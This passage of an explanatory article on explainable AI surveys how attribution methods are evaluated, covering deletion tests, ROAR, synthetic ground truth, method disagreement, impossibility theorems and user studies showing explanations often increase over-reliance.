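| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached immediately. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

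Answers were correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters became better at predicting the program, as a good explanation should help them do. But the study had no control group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned to expect strange moves rather than learned the particular concepts, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs AlphaZero's activations and the continuations it explored. It produces examples rather than descriptions, so it takes an expert to learn from them.

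## How can you tell whether an explanation is correct and useful?

Testing explanations on people, as in the study with the chess grandmasters, takes time and money, so most researchers test them automatically. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 400 automatic tests from 362 publications into 41 groups. The tests in 21 of these groups measure faithfulness, at least in part. Few of the tests come with a threshold for a good explanation, so a result means little until researchers compare it with the result for another method or for random scores.

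### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the parts of an image that an explanation rates highest, a few percent at a time, and records the class score after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly and the area under its curve should be small. For example, the score might be 0.9 for the whole image and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of it, which gives an area of 0.30. Removing parts in random order might give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an area of 0.55. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-rated parts first, so a larger area is better. The two tests are the image versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

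The result depends on what replaces the removed parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show this with a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They replaced patches with black, with white or with the scan's lowest intensity. They also tried an attention mask, which stops the transformer from attending to a patch, so that nothing has to replace it. The table gives the deletion areas for some of their methods, where lower is better:

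| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat random order. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, and every area was close to one third, the confidence of a three-way guess. The patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. With the attention mask, however, the best two methods did far better than random order. A researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless for this model.

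Poolpol and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the methods' ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout do swap first place, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The paper also gives two different results for another method, GMAR, on what appears to be the same test.

Grad-CAM explains one class, while plain attention rollout gives the same heatmap for every class, so comparing them directly can be unfair. Averaging Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes raised its area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from knowing which class to explain. These results come from one model with 57% accuracy, tested on 116 cases.

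### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around unfamiliar inputs in 2018, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as half of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the result with that of a network trained after random removal.

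If an explanation method ranks pixels well, removing its top-ranked pixels and retraining the network should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. Several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did not pass this test. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified about 64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77% for the original network.

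ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the explanation describes. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Marginal removal correctly gives all the credit to x₁, but a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. ROAR measures how much information the removed features held that the remaining ones lack, which is a property of the data.

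A model can also infer the class from the shape of the removed area, such as a bird-shaped hole. ROAD (remove and debias), by Yao Rong and colleagues (2022), fills the hole with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels. This hides the outline and makes retraining unnecessary, which saves up to 99% of the computation. The Quantus library implements ROAD and many of the other tests in this section.

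### Stability

An applicant would reasonably distrust an explanation that changes completely when their income changes by one euro. A common stability test takes the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ close to x. If two applicants differ by 0.1 and their explanations are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), the ratio is about 4.2.

A method can have a low ratio and reveal nothing about the model. For example, a method that highlights the centre of every image has a ratio of 0. An explanation with a high ratio can still be correct, because the model's output may change sharply between two similar inputs. Some versions of the test therefore divide by the change in the model's output instead of the change in its input. Stability is worth checking only in a method that has already passed a test of faithfulness.

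### Comparing explanations with a known truth

These tests are all indirect, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network's prediction. The most common kind of test in the VXAI review, found in 119 sources, compares explanations with a supposed truth. Some of these sources use passages or objects that people marked, which measures plausibility. Others use artificial data, for which researchers can work out what the model relies on.

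In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings, beak and tail. To find the true importance of the wings, they delete them and measure how far the model's score drops. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not off-distribution.

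They apply this idea to three types of data. For images, they turn each bird into a black-and-white silhouette. For time series, they follow the outline of the silhouette and record each point's distance from the centre. For tables, they use three columns with values between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. A column's true importance is how much the score drops when they lower that column's value by one step.

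The main measure is similarity:

similarity = Σⱼ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

where e is the explanation and g the truth, each scaled to add up to 1. If the truth is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the explanation is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the similarity is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect explanation scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
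| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| TSHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The test almost guarantees the gradient's score of 0.98 on tabular data. The effect of one small step is nearly the gradient times the size of the step, and scaling removes the size. The benchmark therefore compares the gradient with something very close to itself, so the high score is weak evidence that this simplest method explains the model well.

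The other methods, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, measured something different because they all compared the input with a baseline of zero. Consider the model 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃ at (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The effects of one step are in the proportions 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Measured from zero, the columns contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 of the total. These shares are exactly right as contributions relative to zero, but their similarity to the "truth" is only 0.68, not far above what the three methods scored.

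KernelSHAP also had only 25 samples per explanation. On the tables, 25 samples will usually cover all eight subsets of the three columns, so the baseline is a better explanation for KernelSHAP's low score there. The silhouettes have many more regions to combine, so 25 samples may have been too few for them.

KernelSHAP's similarity to the truth on time series was only 0.007, almost certainly lower than if it had given every time step the same score. Its similarity would have been 0.008 if it had put all its credit on ten of 1,251 equally important steps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest the score was low partly because they treated each step as a separate feature and used a small set of background series. The result is a good reason not to run KernelSHAP on single time steps, but not to reject Shapley values for windows, since TSHAP scored 0.424.

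On the silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest AUC, 0.932, while the three gradient methods had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56. This AUC compares important pixels with randomly chosen ones. LIME works on regions that separate the bird from the background, so it scores well by finding the bird, even if it highlights the wrong part. Results also vary widely around the averages. The similarity for Integrated Gradients has a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the largest possible for an average of 0.38, so most of its heatmaps must have been either nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

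### The disagreement problem

No test settles which explanation is right, so it matters how often explanations differ. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

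The interviews led to six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position. If one method lists debt, income and age, and another lists debt, age and late payments, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. The other measures account for signs or compare the order of chosen features.

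Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods. For a news classifier, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored the same regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Some of the higher figures mean little because, for example, one dataset had only seven columns. Any two lists of five of those columns must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6.

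On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. This is expected because the gradient and SmoothGrad give rates of change, while the other two give amounts. In such cases, both explanations can be correct. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, which would at least show readers when two methods measure different things.

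In practice, people seem to choose between explanations by the method's reputation. Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, and the participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. They often chose a method because it had better theory behind it, was newer, or matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements, comes from only 14 people. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured faithfulness.

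*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Agreement is convenient, but it doesn't prove that the methods are right. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real defendants by race but switched to a harmless column when its input looked like one of the altered rows that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Both methods often ranked the harmless column as the most important, so anyone who relied on their agreement could have approved a racist model.

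### Do the tests agree with each other?

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran 17 explanation methods and 20 tests on photographs, medical images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 7,560 combinations of method, test, model and dataset. The tests often contradicted each other. On images, an attention method that uses relevance propagation ranked first on three tests of faithfulness and last on another. For occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, the tests agreed more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases.

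How well a method did also depended on the type of data. LIME was among the least faithful methods on images but among the better ones on point clouds. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the data, was consistently near the top for faithfulness and stability. None of the 18 earlier comparisons that Klein and colleagues reviewed included it.

LATEC also reports that rankings of explanation methods usually carry over between networks for the same type of data, while Nishankar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.35. The two results are partly compatible. LATEC combines many tests, which reduces the influence of any single test's quirks, and it reports an exception for the Grad-CAM family, whose rankings did change with the network. Nishankar and colleagues also included newer transformers with unusual kinds of attention.

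LATEC doesn't include text, tables or time series. M4, a 2023 benchmark by Xuhong Li and colleagues, covers images and text, but only tests faithfulness. A developer who works with tables or sensor data therefore can't rely on either benchmark to choose a method. The VXAI review recommends running several different tests on the actual model and including random scores as a comparison. Reporting results for each class separately also helps, since the mix of classes can change a ranking.

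### What attributions cannot tell you

Suppose an applicant's income has a positive score. It is natural to conclude that a higher income would raise the model's output further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this conclusion can be no better than a guess. Three models with one feature x show why. Each attribution is for x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

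| Model | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| A: x | 1 | Output rises |
| B: 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 1 | Output falls |
| C: 1 − x/3 up to 0.75, then x | 0 | Output rises |

With only one feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between 0 and 1. A and B therefore get the same score even though they respond to a change in x in opposite ways. A and C are identical near x = 1, yet judging by C's score, x doesn't seem to matter.

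The theorem concerns how the output changes when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. It holds under four conditions:

- The method is complete. Its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or a whole dataset.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
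- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the neighbourhood of size δ, and the baseline gives some probability to values in that range but outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain every model that follows the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood, depending there on feature j alone, and that consists of two linear pieces outside it.

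SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and reasonably large neural networks meet the last. Now take any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity be its worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity its worst-case chance of recognising the other. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can beat it.

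This describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used a simple threshold on the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They checked these answers by running the networks on altered inputs. Both methods were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

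Despite the theorem, the scores can still be correct as an account of the difference from the baseline. For a linear model, they also show the effect of a change, and for a tiny change the gradient is enough. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs, as a search for counterfactuals does, but this takes more computing. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for a model with a limited slope, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to ten features at once more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

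*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups can succeed on these functions, which is another reason to score regions, phrases and windows.

### Do explanations help people?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it, and researchers often don't check whether it is useful. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in the last stage of its selection. Eighty-four contained no study with users, and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. Only 82 met all the criteria, which included a real AI model and participants with relevant knowledge.

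One sensible test is whether people predict a model's output better after reading explanations of it. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried this with five methods on text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped people predict how changing the input would change the output. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones helped them.

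Understanding a model better doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see a simple model's weights predicted its outputs more accurately, but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them. In a 2020 study, Julius Adebayo and colleagues gave people heatmaps from defective image classifiers. Participants recognised the bad classifiers mainly by their wrong predictions rather than their heatmaps.

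Most explanations are meant to help people make better decisions when they use a model. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people decided better with a model's predictions and explanations than on their own, but no better than with the predictions alone, so the improvement apparently came from the predictions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The null result for fraud analysts from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues fits this pattern.

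The main danger is over-reliance, or accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps that showed the model relying on irrelevant features recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

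Written explanations have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both its right and its wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources they could check or when its explanation contradicted itself.

In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made it much easier to verify the AI's answer than to solve the maze unaided. This may be why attributions rarely improve decisions. A person can follow a proposed route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit, but a loan officer can't use a score of 0.3 for "late payments" to check whether the applicant will repay.
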